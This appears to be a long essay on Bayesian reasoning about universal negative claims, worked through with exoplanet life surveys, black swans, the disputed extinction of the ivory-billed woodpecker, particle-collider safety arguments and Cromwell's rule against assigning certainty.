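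They repeated the calculation with five different priors. One is Laplace's uniform prior, which they consider rather optimistic because it gives so much weight to life being common. A still more optimistic prior adds the solar system to it as data, counting Earth as a success and Venus and Mars as failures. The rule of three, with 6.9 in place of 3, gives limits of 0.17 for 40 planets and 0.09 for 80. With the solar-system prior, the limits are about 0.19 and 0.10, so the round figures hold fairly well even with this optimistic prior. The choice of prior matters much more when there are only a few planets.

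The telescopes now being planned would probably examine fewer than 40 planets. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory might check about 20 planets for oxygen, and finding none would give a limit of 23%. The smaller version of LIFE, a proposed European-led mission, would find about six planets similar to Earth, and a null result would give a limit of 57%.

These limits are much weaker than the claim that "there is no life out there". If the galaxy has 20 billion suitable planets, a limit of 0.2 still allows four billion of them to have life.

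All of this assumes that astronomers never overlook life on a planet they have examined. Angerhausen and colleagues also consider a case in which 20% of the "no life" results are wrong. The best estimate of the share of planets with life then can't fall below 20%, however many planets the survey covers. They call this assumption pessimistic, and it is very pessimistic, because it fixes the share of "no life" results that are wrong regardless of how many planets have life. If life is rare, hardly any of those results can be wrong. A survey that misses life on 20% of the planets that have it needs to cover about 50 planets to provide as much evidence as a perfect survey of 40.

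### European swans and a worldwide claim

Every formula in this section uses the number of swans but not where they lived. The answers would be the same if all 1,000 white swans had come from one lake in Holland.

The formulas assume that it doesn't matter which swans the traveller happened to see. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this idea precise with the concept of exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable for a person who thinks they are equally likely to come in any order. Someone who suspects that the colour of swans varies by continent cannot treat European and Australian swans as exchangeable. Zabell makes the same point about ravens, noting that people mostly see the ones in their own neighbourhood, which is not much like drawing balls at random from an urn.

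Suppose the traveller in the earlier calculation still gives 10% to "all swans everywhere are white", but now also gives 5% to "all European swans are white, but some swans elsewhere are not", and spreads the remaining 85% uniformly over θ. Under both claims, all European swans are white, so seeing white swans in Europe can't change the 2 to 1 odds between them. The probability that all swans everywhere are white rises to 66.3% after 1,000 white European swans, and only to 66.7% after a million.

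The earlier calculation reached 99.1% only because it left out the regional possibility, which amounts to giving that possibility a probability of zero. Even 5% was probably too low, because by 1697 Europeans had been bringing home reports of unfamiliar animals from other continents for two centuries.

A single swan from Australia would have been more informative than the extra million from Europe. Suppose the regional claim implies that half of Australia's swans are non-white. One white Australian swan would then have raised the probability that all swans are white from 66% to about 79%, and a black one would have refuted the claim. Following Popper's advice to look where the law is most likely to fail, the traveller would have gone to Australia.

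Carnap also saw that variety matters. He imagined three physicists who each heat 100 pieces of metal to test whether all metals expand when heated. One uses only iron, another iron and copper, and the third six different metals. The third has the best evidence, and Carnap says that his system gives the hypothesis the highest degree of confirmation on that evidence. But the system can take account only of the kinds of variety that someone has thought to describe. If a traveller records that each swan is white but not where they saw it, the system can't treat sightings that include Australia as stronger evidence than the same number made at home.

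The same thing can happen with numbers. Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but those numbers are all small compared with the ones that remain. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for any number n from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every n up to 906,150,256 but false for the next. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of that failure would have been about one in 900 million.

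Searches for aliens have this problem in more than one way. Angerhausen and colleagues note that planets near the Sun may not be typical of the galaxy, and examining twice as many nearby planets wouldn't help with that. In *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-hosting Systems*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) report that they searched seven nearby star systems with FAST, a Chinese radio telescope 500 metres across, and found nothing. They conclude that none of the seven has a transmitter sending a steady, narrow signal at more than about 400 megawatts within the band of frequencies they observed, assuming it broadcasts equally in all directions. Any of the seven could still have a weaker transmitter, or one on another frequency.

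A charitable hearer could take Europeans before 1697 who said "all swans are white" to mean only the swans of Europe. In that sense the claim stayed true after de Vlamingh's voyage, until people began keeping black swans in European parks. But the narrower claim gave no grounds for predicting the colour of a swan in Australia.

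## "The ivory-billed woodpecker is extinct": when a search has failed

The ivory-billed woodpecker was the largest woodpecker in the United States, about half a metre long, with black and white feathers and a white bill. It lived in old forests across the Southeast until loggers cut most of them down, and collectors shot many of the birds that were left. "The ivory-billed woodpecker is extinct" is a universal claim, like "all swans are white". Europeans before 1697 had never looked for swans in Australia, but people have spent decades looking for this woodpecker in the places where it was most likely to be.

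### From 1944 to the present

*Multiple lines of evidence suggest the persistence of the Ivory-billed Woodpecker* (Latta and colleagues, 2023) recounts that a search of the bird's range in the late 1930s put the number of surviving birds at about 22. The last American sighting that ornithologists generally accept was in April 1944, in the Singer Tract, a Louisiana forest.

Cuba had ivory-bills too. *Video evidence and other information*, a paper whose author thinks the bird may survive, reports that an expedition found a small population there in 1948. Some biologists count the Cuban birds as a subspecies and others as a separate species, so they could disagree about whether a live bird in Cuba would refute "the ivory-billed woodpecker is extinct".

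In 2004 and 2005 observers at Bayou DeView, an Arkansas swamp, reported several sightings of the ivory-billed woodpecker and made a short video. In 2005 a team announced the bird's rediscovery in a scientific journal. Critics replied that the video showed a pileated woodpecker, a common species that looks similar. *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* describes the evidence for the rediscovery as a brief sighting and a pixelated image. This evidence prompted a large search. The Wildlife Society's *USFWS to reconsider ivory-billed woodpecker extinction status* (2022) reports that between 2006 and 2010 the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and its partners covered 523,000 acres in eight states without finding definitive evidence of a living bird.

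In September 2021 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2021) proposed removing the woodpecker and 22 other species from the American list of endangered species because they were extinct. This was only a proposal, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ivory-billed woodpecker, 22 other species are now extinct, U.S. says* (2021) reported that the government had "declared them extinct".

The Service held a public hearing on the woodpecker, by request, in January 2022. That July it gave itself six more months to decide, citing "substantial disagreement" among experts, and asked for clear photographs or video that "can be repeatedly interpreted the same way by independent observers" (Federal Register, 2022). It published its final decision on the other species in October 2023, in *Removal of 21 Species From the List of Endangered and Threatened Wildlife* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2023). It withdrew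 its proposal for one plant after new surveys and left the woodpecker for a separate ruling.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still hasn't decided whether to delist the ivory-billed woodpecker as extinct. Its *National Workplan to Address Downlisting and Delisting Recommendations* (2026) lists the bird as endangered and schedules the decision for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

### What a gap in sightings shows

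Conservationists once used rules of thumb, such as calling a species extinct if nobody had seen it for 50 years. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Solow proposed a test that accounts for how often people used to see the species.

Suppose people have seen a species n times, most recently in year t, and it is now year T. If the species is still alive and people see it at a constant rate, each sighting was equally likely to fall anywhere in the T years. The chance that a given sighting falls in the first t years is t/T, so the chance that all n do is

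(t/T)^n

With ten sightings, the last in year 40, this is 11% in year 50 and 0.1% in year 80.

These figures are easy to misread. The 11% is the chance of so long a gap if the species survives, not the chance that it survives. To get the second from the first, we also need to know how well extinction would explain the same record. Solow's Bayes factor (another name for a likelihood ratio) compares the two:

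(n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n − 1) − 1)

A value above 1 favours survival, and a value below 1 favours extinction.

To derive it, let λ be the number of sightings per year while the species is alive. If the species has survived to year T, the probability of the record is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT). If it died out in year E, E replaces T. Because λ is unknown, Solow averages over its possible values with a prior proportional to 1/λ, and the two expressions become proportional to 1/T^n and 1/E^n. He then averages the second over all possible years of extinction, treating each as equally likely. Years before t contribute nothing, because people can't see an extinct species. Dividing the result for survival by the result for extinction gives the formula.

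For ten sightings, the last in year 40, the factor is 1.4 in year 50 and 0.018 in year 80. Someone who started at even odds would give the species a 58% chance of being alive in year 50 and a 1.7% chance in year 80.

The year-50 record slightly favours survival, even though the test gives only 11%, because extinction doesn't explain the record well either. If the species had died out at a random time in those 50 years, there was an 80% chance that it would have done so before year 40, but people were still seeing it then.

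Smith and Solow, in *Missing and presumed lost*, apply the test to the Caribbean monk seal. They count from a sighting in 1915, which leaves four later ones, the last in 1952. By 2011 the test gives (37/96)^4, or 2.2%, and they conclude that it is safe to call the seal extinct. That seems too quick, because the Bayes factor for the same record is 0.18, so someone who started at even odds should still give the seal a 15% chance of being alive.

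They then drop the assumption of a constant sighting rate. As a species becomes rarer, people see it less often, so a long gap without sightings is less surprising if a few animals are left. If the sighting rate was falling exponentially, the 2.2% becomes 17%. Smith and Solow point out that the record shows no sign of a decline before 1952, but five sightings would be unlikely to reveal one.

The rate also depends on how much people look. The coelacanth, a large deep-water fish, had no recorded sighting until someone caught one in 1938.

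This matters for the most confident published estimate about the woodpecker. A 2011 analysis cited by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used the dates of museum specimens collected between 1853 and 1932 to put the chance that the species survived into this century below 0.000064, or about one in 16,000. Specimens can become scarcer because there are fewer birds or because fewer people are shooting them for museums, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how collecting would have continued if the birds had survived.

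### Doubtful sightings

This assumes that every sighting is genuine. People have kept reporting ivory-bills since 1944, and if even one of those reports is right, the gap since the last genuine sighting is shorter than it looks.

Solow, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertain sightings and the extinction of the Ivory-Billed Woodpecker*, used a record from 1897 to 2010 with 39 certain sightings and 29 uncertain ones. Their method models valid and invalid sightings separately and estimates from the record how much weight to give the uncertain ones. The Bayes factor in favour of extinction was 4.03, so someone who started at even odds would end up with an 80% probability that the bird is extinct.

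Leaving out the uncertain sightings makes an enormous difference. If the last certain sighting was in 1944, Solow's 1993 formula favours extinction by more than three trillion to one. That number is not credible, because it depends on the assumption that people would keep seeing a nearly extinct bird as often as they did in 1900.

Researchers also disagree about how to include uncertain sightings. Solow and Beet (2014), in *On uncertain sightings and inference about extinction*, ran two models on the woodpecker. In the first, the certain sightings and the valid uncertain ones come from a single process, so a later uncertain sighting can help fill the gap after the last certain one. In the second, they come from independent processes, and the end of the certain sightings is strong evidence against survival. The first model did not favour extinction, but the second did. *Non homogeneous Poisson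 process*, a later paper whose model lets the sighting rates rise or fall, concludes that the bird is extinct.

Solow and Beet also noticed that every uncertain sighting in the earlier record came after the last certain one, and they think this is an artefact. People probably didn't question reports of ivory-bills while they still expected to see them. If so, the labels "certain" and "uncertain" partly reflect what people already believed about the bird.

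Steven Latta, who directs field research at the National Aviary in Pittsburgh, says he has seen an ivory-bill, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Scientists debate protections over endangered bird*. Such reports from experienced ornithologists do not settle whether the species survives, because searchers also see a great many pileated woodpeckers, which they can mistake for ivory-bills. Suppose, with invented figures, that they see 20,000 pileated woodpeckers in a few seasons and mistake one in 2,000 for an ivory-bill. They would report ten ivory-bills even if the species were extinct. Ten reports would then be evidence that it survives only if a living population would have produced noticeably more.

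The lack of a clear photograph is evidence too. If one genuine encounter in a hundred produced an indisputable picture, the chance of getting none from 200 genuine encounters would be about 13%. Anyone who thinks most of the reports are genuine therefore has to say the bird is extremely hard to photograph. Some do, and *Video evidence and other information* quotes John Dennis, who took part in the Cuban discovery, as saying that it is "next to impossible" to photograph an ivory-bill in a southern swamp without finding a nest.

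### How thoroughly did they look?

Most of the models above use only the dates of sightings. *Bayesian updating to estimate extinction from sequential observation data* points out that Solow and Beet's model, for example, ignores how hard people searched and how likely they were to succeed.

Scott, Ramsey and colleagues (2008), in *When is an “Extinct” Species Really Extinct?*, calculated these detection probabilities for two tracts in Arkansas that teams had searched over two winters. They assumed that a searcher would see any ivory-bill within 25 metres while walking, or within 50 metres while standing still, which is about right for pileated woodpeckers. On that basis, the teams had effectively covered about half of each tract each winter. If a tract had one ivory-bill, they had roughly a 75% chance of seeing it in at least one of the winters. If it had two or more, the chance of seeing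 at least one was about 95% or higher.

Scott and colleagues started from a 50% probability that each tract had no ivory-bills. After searches found none, that probability rose only to 70% in one tract and 75% in the other.

The small increase comes partly from the prior on the number of birds, which is a Poisson distribution. If the probability of no birds is 50%, it gives a 69% chance that a tract with any ivory-bills has exactly one. If Q is the prior probability that there are none and p is the chance of seeing each bird, the posterior is Q^(1 − p). The published 70% and 75% match p = 0.48 and p = 0.59, which are coverage figures for a single winter. Combining both winters gives about 85% for each tract.

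One can also question a prior that expects a lone bird. No ivory-bill could have lived from 1944 to 2004, so any survivors must have come from a population that kept breeding. If the tract held either no birds or at least two, a failed search would raise the probability that it was empty from 50% to about 94% or more. That figure assumes that the chances of seeing each bird are independent. If a pair always stayed together, so that searchers saw both or neither, the chance of seeing them would be 75%, as for one bird, and the probability that the tract was empty would rise only to 80%.

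The two tracts made up only about an eighth of the suitable forest in the Arkansas study area. Scott and colleagues put the chance of detection at 93% if the whole area had 20 birds, 74% if it had ten and 49% if it had five. These figures are correct only if the searchers were certain to see any bird inside the two tracts. If they had a 75% chance of seeing each bird there, the figures fall to about 86%, 63% and 39%.

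Later searches covered much more ground. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service cites an analysis which found that few ivory-bills, if any, could have gone undetected in the Big Woods of Arkansas between 2005 and 2009.

People who think the bird survives answer that searchers have mostly looked in the wrong places. *Comments on "Echo of extinction"* responds to a critic who had cited birdwatchers' reports of pileated woodpeckers along the Pearl River, in Louisiana and Mississippi, where its author had searched for eight years. In the remote parts of his study area, away from roads, he counts only 16 such reports, 12 of them from a single Cornell team in February 2007. This is a fair reply to the argument that thousands of birdwatchers would have noticed the bird, but it doesn't answer the null results from teams who went into the swamps to look for it.

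The same argument came up over the po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service removed from the endangered species list in 2023. A reviewer objected that the po'ouli is so quiet and inconspicuous that even experienced observers miss it. The Service agreed that its standard counts were of limited use for this species, and relied instead on field workers who had spent thousands of hours around the last known birds. Its conclusion said that the species "is extinct", but its explanation gave the charitable reading of that claim, that the po'ouli was "extremely unlikely" to have survived undetected.

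### Species that came back

Unlike the claim that there are no aliens in the galaxy, declarations of extinction have a track record, and some have been badly wrong. Scott and colleagues recount that people considered the Bermuda petrel extinct by 1621, but in 1951 someone found a small breeding colony. People have also rediscovered the ivory-bill more than once after thinking it was extinct.

A good search can fail too. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a snail in the Seychelles that nobody had seen since 1997. Exhaustive surveys designed to find it failed in 2005 and 2006, but it turned up again in 2014.

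In 2006 scientists searched 3,500 kilometres of the Yangtze for its river dolphin, found none, and declared it extinct in August 2007. Later that month, someone reportedly filmed one. Scott and colleagues call this only a possible sighting, so it may belong with the doubtful woodpecker sightings rather than with the petrel.

Counting rediscoveries isn't enough to work out how often people are wrong to call a species extinct. The count has to be divided by the number of species that people had called extinct, and many "rediscovered" species were never in that group. Nobody had seen them for decades, often because nobody had looked. Counting them as mistaken extinction claims makes such claims seem less reliable than they were.

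Other problems make the record look better than it should. No sighting can confirm a correct declaration, and a mistaken one counts as an error only after someone finds the species. Recent declarations have had less time to be disproved. People may also stop looking once a species is declared extinct, which makes a mistake less likely to be found. A fair comparison would take species that a named authority had declared extinct by a certain date and follow them for the same length of time with a similar amount of searching.

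We should also expect a few errors. If well-calibrated conservationists declare species extinct when they are 95% sure, about one declaration in 20 will be wrong.

The average error rate for all species shouldn't be applied to the woodpecker either, because it includes species that are much easier to miss, such as small snails on remote islands. The ivory-bill is half a metre long, with white wing patches visible from far away, and it lived in a country full of birdwatchers. The petrel is a reason not to give the ivory-bill's survival a probability of zero, but most of the estimate should come from the searches for the woodpecker itself.

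### When to say "extinct"

How sure the Service should be before it removes the woodpecker from the list depends on what happens if it is wrong. If any birds survive, ending legal protection could allow somebody to destroy their habitat. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Ivory-billed woodpecker falls silent, as 23 species go extinct*, Craig Hilton-Taylor of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main worldwide list of threatened species, warns that conservation funding stops when a species is declared extinct. A mistaken declaration can then cause the extinction, which biologists call "Romeo's error", after Romeo, who killed himself because he wrongly believed Juliet was dead.

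Waiting to declare the woodpecker extinct can also divert money from species that people could still save. The 2005 announcement led the government to pay for recovery plans for a bird that may already have been extinct.

Let A be the cost of declaring a living species extinct, and B the cost of keeping an extinct one on the list. If p is the probability that it is extinct, the expected cost of declaring is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of waiting is p × B. Declaring is the better choice when

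p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly declaring the woodpecker extinct is as bad as wrongly keeping it on the list, the threshold for declaring extinction is 50%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 98%. An official who is 95% sure that the woodpecker is extinct should then keep it on the list, and she would not be contradicting herself.

The costs change what she should do without changing how likely the bird is to be alive. Its place on the endangered list is therefore weak evidence that it survives. The Monitor quotes a supporter of the listing, who says it makes states think about managing the bird's habitat "on the off chance it still exists". That argument works even if the chance is very small, because other animals live in those forests.

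A researcher who wants to know how many species have died out would do better to add up the probabilities of extinction than to count the species declared extinct. Suppose 100 missing species each have an 80% chance of being extinct. If a species is declared extinct only when the probability reaches 95%, the official count is zero, though the best estimate is 80. That caution makes sense for each species but gives a badly wrong total.

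The IUCN calls a species extinct only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". It expects thorough surveys across the species' range, at the right season and in the right habitat. It doesn't give a number for "no reasonable doubt", but a strict standard makes sense for an organisation worried about Romeo's error. In 2021 Hilton-Taylor said the IUCN was not listing the ivory-bill as extinct, because some might survive in Cuba, although a 2016 expedition there had found none.

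The IUCN tags a Critically Endangered species "Possibly Extinct" if it is probably gone but doesn't meet this standard. The species stays listed among those that need protection, and anyone counting extinctions can see that it may need to be included.

The American list has no such tag, so the Service must either keep the woodpecker on it as endangered or take it off as extinct. From 2013 onwards, its staff included a milder recommendation, "presumed extinct", in their yearly internal status reports.

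## "The collider will not destroy the Earth": claims of almost no chance

If physicists wrongly declare a particle collider safe, everybody may die. That is far worse than the woodpecker losing its last forest, which may happen if the Fish and Wildlife Service wrongly declares it extinct. Confidence of 98% might be enough to declare the woodpecker extinct, but it is far too low to declare a collider safe, so the argument is about chances of disaster as small as one in a million or one in a billion.

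The controversy began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that a magazine reader worried the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but that the collider might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new kind of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" either, but by then newspapers had taken an interest.

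On 18 July the *Sunday Times* revealed that Brookhaven had set up a committee to investigate, according to Physics World's *newspaper heightens collider fears*. The next day the laboratory's director, John Marburger, announced that responsible scientists had found "no chance" of a disaster. The committee's review came out in October.

### What the Moon's survival shows

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by a committee that included Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, considers three disasters. The collisions might make a black hole that swallows the Earth. They might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or they might make a strangelet that turns ordinary nuclei into more strange matter until the whole planet is gone.

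Jaffe and colleagues dismissed the black hole because gravity in a RHIC collision would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of about 10^22. To assess the danger to empty space, they relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from outer space that have been colliding with one another and with other matter for billions of years. According to a 1983 estimate, about 10^47 collisions like those at RHIC have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us by now, and none has destroyed the universe. RHIC was expected to add 2 × 10^11 more. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit on the risk of about 2 × 10^-36.

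A strangelet disaster needs four things to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, a collision can make one, and the lump has a negative charge, because nuclei would repel a positive one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10^28 times without destroying it.

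The Moon's survival is poor evidence that RHIC is safe if only slow strangelets are dangerous. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the products keep moving very fast, and a strangelet might break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close the gap by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space, some of which would leave slow strangelets. Stars would eventually sweep these up, and a star turning into strange matter would look like a supernova. Astronomers see few supernovae, which limits the risk to 2 × 10^-8 over RHIC's planned ten years. But this argument also fails if a strangelet lasts long enough to destroy the Earth but decays before it reaches a star.

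Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that anyone can avoid every limit of this kind by proposing strange enough particles. They relied on theory instead, and called the disasters "firmly excluded by compelling arguments".

### Kent's 120 deaths

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent complains that both groups that assessed the risk at first treated the cosmic-ray limits as reassuring by themselves. He multiplies the limits by the world's population, then six billion, to get expected deaths. A risk of 2 × 10^-8 gives 120 deaths, and the weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven review, one in 100,000, gives 60,000. In the original review that limit was about one in 10,000, and the committee said it left "a comfortable margin of error".

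These are upper limits, as Kent stresses, and the true risk may be zero. He asks whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the limit. RHIC would never have got permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, say through a radiation leak. Kent seems right that a limit this weak isn't enough, though De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the population. Kent's argument doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous, and he says himself in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the flaws he found don't affect the theoretical case.

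How could four good physicists find one in 10,000 comfortable? Kent offers a guess. If RHIC were almost certain to make a killer strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the chance of the Moon surviving would be around e^-10,000. That looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC has a one in 10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon is 1, and the Moon survives with probability e^-1, or 37%. So the Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster and hardly counts against a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. (By the rule of three from the section on swans, the 95% limit would be three in 10,000.)

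Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they said their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were equal to that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

Kent also asked how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. British rules on nuclear waste did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Scaling that limit up to the whole population gives about 10^-15 per year, or about 10^-22 if future generations count as well. Some officials preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid wiping us out, roughly 10^-9 per year. Kent replied that facing this unavoidable risk does not justify adding another that could be avoided.

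One can fairly object that he leaves out the benefits of the research, but a bigger problem is whether any argument could justify a figure like 10^-22.

### White dwarfs

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, was designed to reach much higher energies. CERN commissioned a safety report by Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (2003) found "no basis for any conceivable threat", as quoted in Physics World.

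According to Johnson, the 2003 report's argument about black holes relied on their evaporating. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and a microscopic one should disappear almost at once. Nearly all physicists believe this, but nobody had observed it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how newer theories had also undermined the older assurance that a collider couldn't make a black hole in the first place. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might then make black holes.

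CERN therefore asked for another review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, covered black holes, strangelets, the collapse of empty space and magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might make protons decay. They calculated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10^22 times, which is about 100,000 times as many collisions as the LHC was planned to make. (CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, a web page for the public, gives the figure as about a million.)

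The difference in speed still leaves a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Matter in the Earth or the Sun would slow a fast, electrically charged black hole until it stopped. Since both have survived, charged black holes must be harmless. But a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth and even the Sun, whereas one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay in the Earth and grow.

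Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close this gap. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that Hawking was wrong, that the black holes lose their charge, and that the Earth traps some of them. How fast a trapped black hole would then grow depends on how far the extra-strong gravity reaches.

If extra dimensions strengthen gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was consumed. If the effect reaches beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays should already have consumed the white dwarfs. These are burnt-out stars so dense that they would stop even a fast, neutral black hole, and astronomers know of some that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies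 whatever the reach is. With seven dimensions of space and time, for example, a black hole would need at least 6 billion years to consume the Earth but no more than about 80 million to consume a white dwarf. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the white dwarf.

Johnson points out that the case narrows to eight white dwarfs. If astronomers have their masses and ages right, a few are enough, because none of them should still exist if the collider could destroy the Earth. Neutron stars, which are denser, provide a further check that works unless cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei and the expected high-energy neutrinos are also missing or behave oddly.

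Claims that the collider was safe became more absolute as they moved away from the calculations. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever", wording that allows for an insignificant risk. Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger". The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, which checked both papers, called the result a "safety proof" and found "no danger of whatever kind", although it also said that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before it could cover much more powerful colliders. CERN's web page quotes Hawking as saying, "The LHC is absolutely safe."

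### The chance that the argument is wrong

None of these physicists published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability of less than 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford.

Can anyone be that sure? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a figure like this answers a different question. It is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

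P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose we conclude from an argument that the risk of disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the total risk. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

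Replacing one in a billion with 10^-40 still leaves a total risk of one in ten million. Past a certain point, a smaller number in the report should not make anyone feel safer. Even if the report calls the disaster impossible, so that P(X|A) is 0, the risk from a flaw in its argument remains.

Ord and colleagues estimated how often arguments are flawed, starting with retractions. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. For arithmetic errors, they looked at hospitals, where 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong even though lives depend on them, and guessed that a simple calculation goes wrong about 1 time in 1,000.

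These figures come from medicine. Physicists may be more careful, or at least have more time, but they have made serious errors too. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction in one of the ingredients. The supernova argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

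RHIC's own safety case turned out to have a hole in it. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. If collisions did destroy planets, anyone still around to think about it would be on a planet that had been lucky. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10^-12 per year. (White dwarfs are better evidence in this respect, because we would still be here to notice if they had gone.)

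The hardest number to estimate is P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument fails. It can be as low as the risk if the argument holds. For example, a calculation that a lottery ticket has a one in 50 million chance of winning could be wrong because somebody rigged the draw. But there is no reason to think they rigged it in favour of this ticket, so its chance is still about one in 50 million. A possible flaw in an argument should raise our estimate of a risk only if the argument was what kept that estimate low.

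For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The risk of disaster if the report was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low and said that the report should not settle the question.

If only the white-dwarf argument were flawed, 0.15% would be far too high, because a mistake about white dwarfs wouldn't make it more likely that extra dimensions exist or that black holes don't evaporate. The figure is harder to defend if everything in the report fails at once.

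Ord and colleagues recognise this, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, a second argument as good as the first would lower the total probability from one in ten million to just over one in a billion.

The arguments have to be independent, though. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single mistake invalidates both, the total probability goes back up to about one in 90 million. Repeated radio searches have the same problem, since they would all miss aliens who use lasers. Kent raised this problem about RHIC, where the limits from cosmic rays relied on some of the same theory as the argument they were supposed to support.

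For black holes, the connection between the arguments strengthens the case for safety. Black holes should lose their charge by a process very similar to the one that makes them evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would show that they are harmless. A disaster could happen only if black holes lost their charge but did not evaporate.

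### Cromwell's rule

Ord's formula gives a reason not to put the risk at exactly zero. More generally, the British statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to give a credence of 0 or 1 to anything except a logical falsehood or a logical truth. He named this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

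Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He thought a person should give this some small probability, perhaps one in a million, because at a probability of zero even astronauts returning with samples of cheese could not change that person's mind. If the samples are a billion times more likely on a cheese moon than on a rocky one, odds of one in a million become 1,000 to 1 in favour of cheese.

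*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, makes certainty look even stranger by converting probabilities to log-odds in decibels. These are 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 always adds 10 decibels, whatever the starting odds.

| Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
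|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 40 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | 50 |
| 1 − 10^-40 | about 10^40 to 1 | 400 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes as much evidence as going from 50% to 91%, though the step looks much smaller. Starting from even odds, reaching Mangano's figure of less than 10^-40 would take forty independent pieces of evidence, each shifting the odds tenfold. No finite amount of evidence leads to 100%. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not a whole number.

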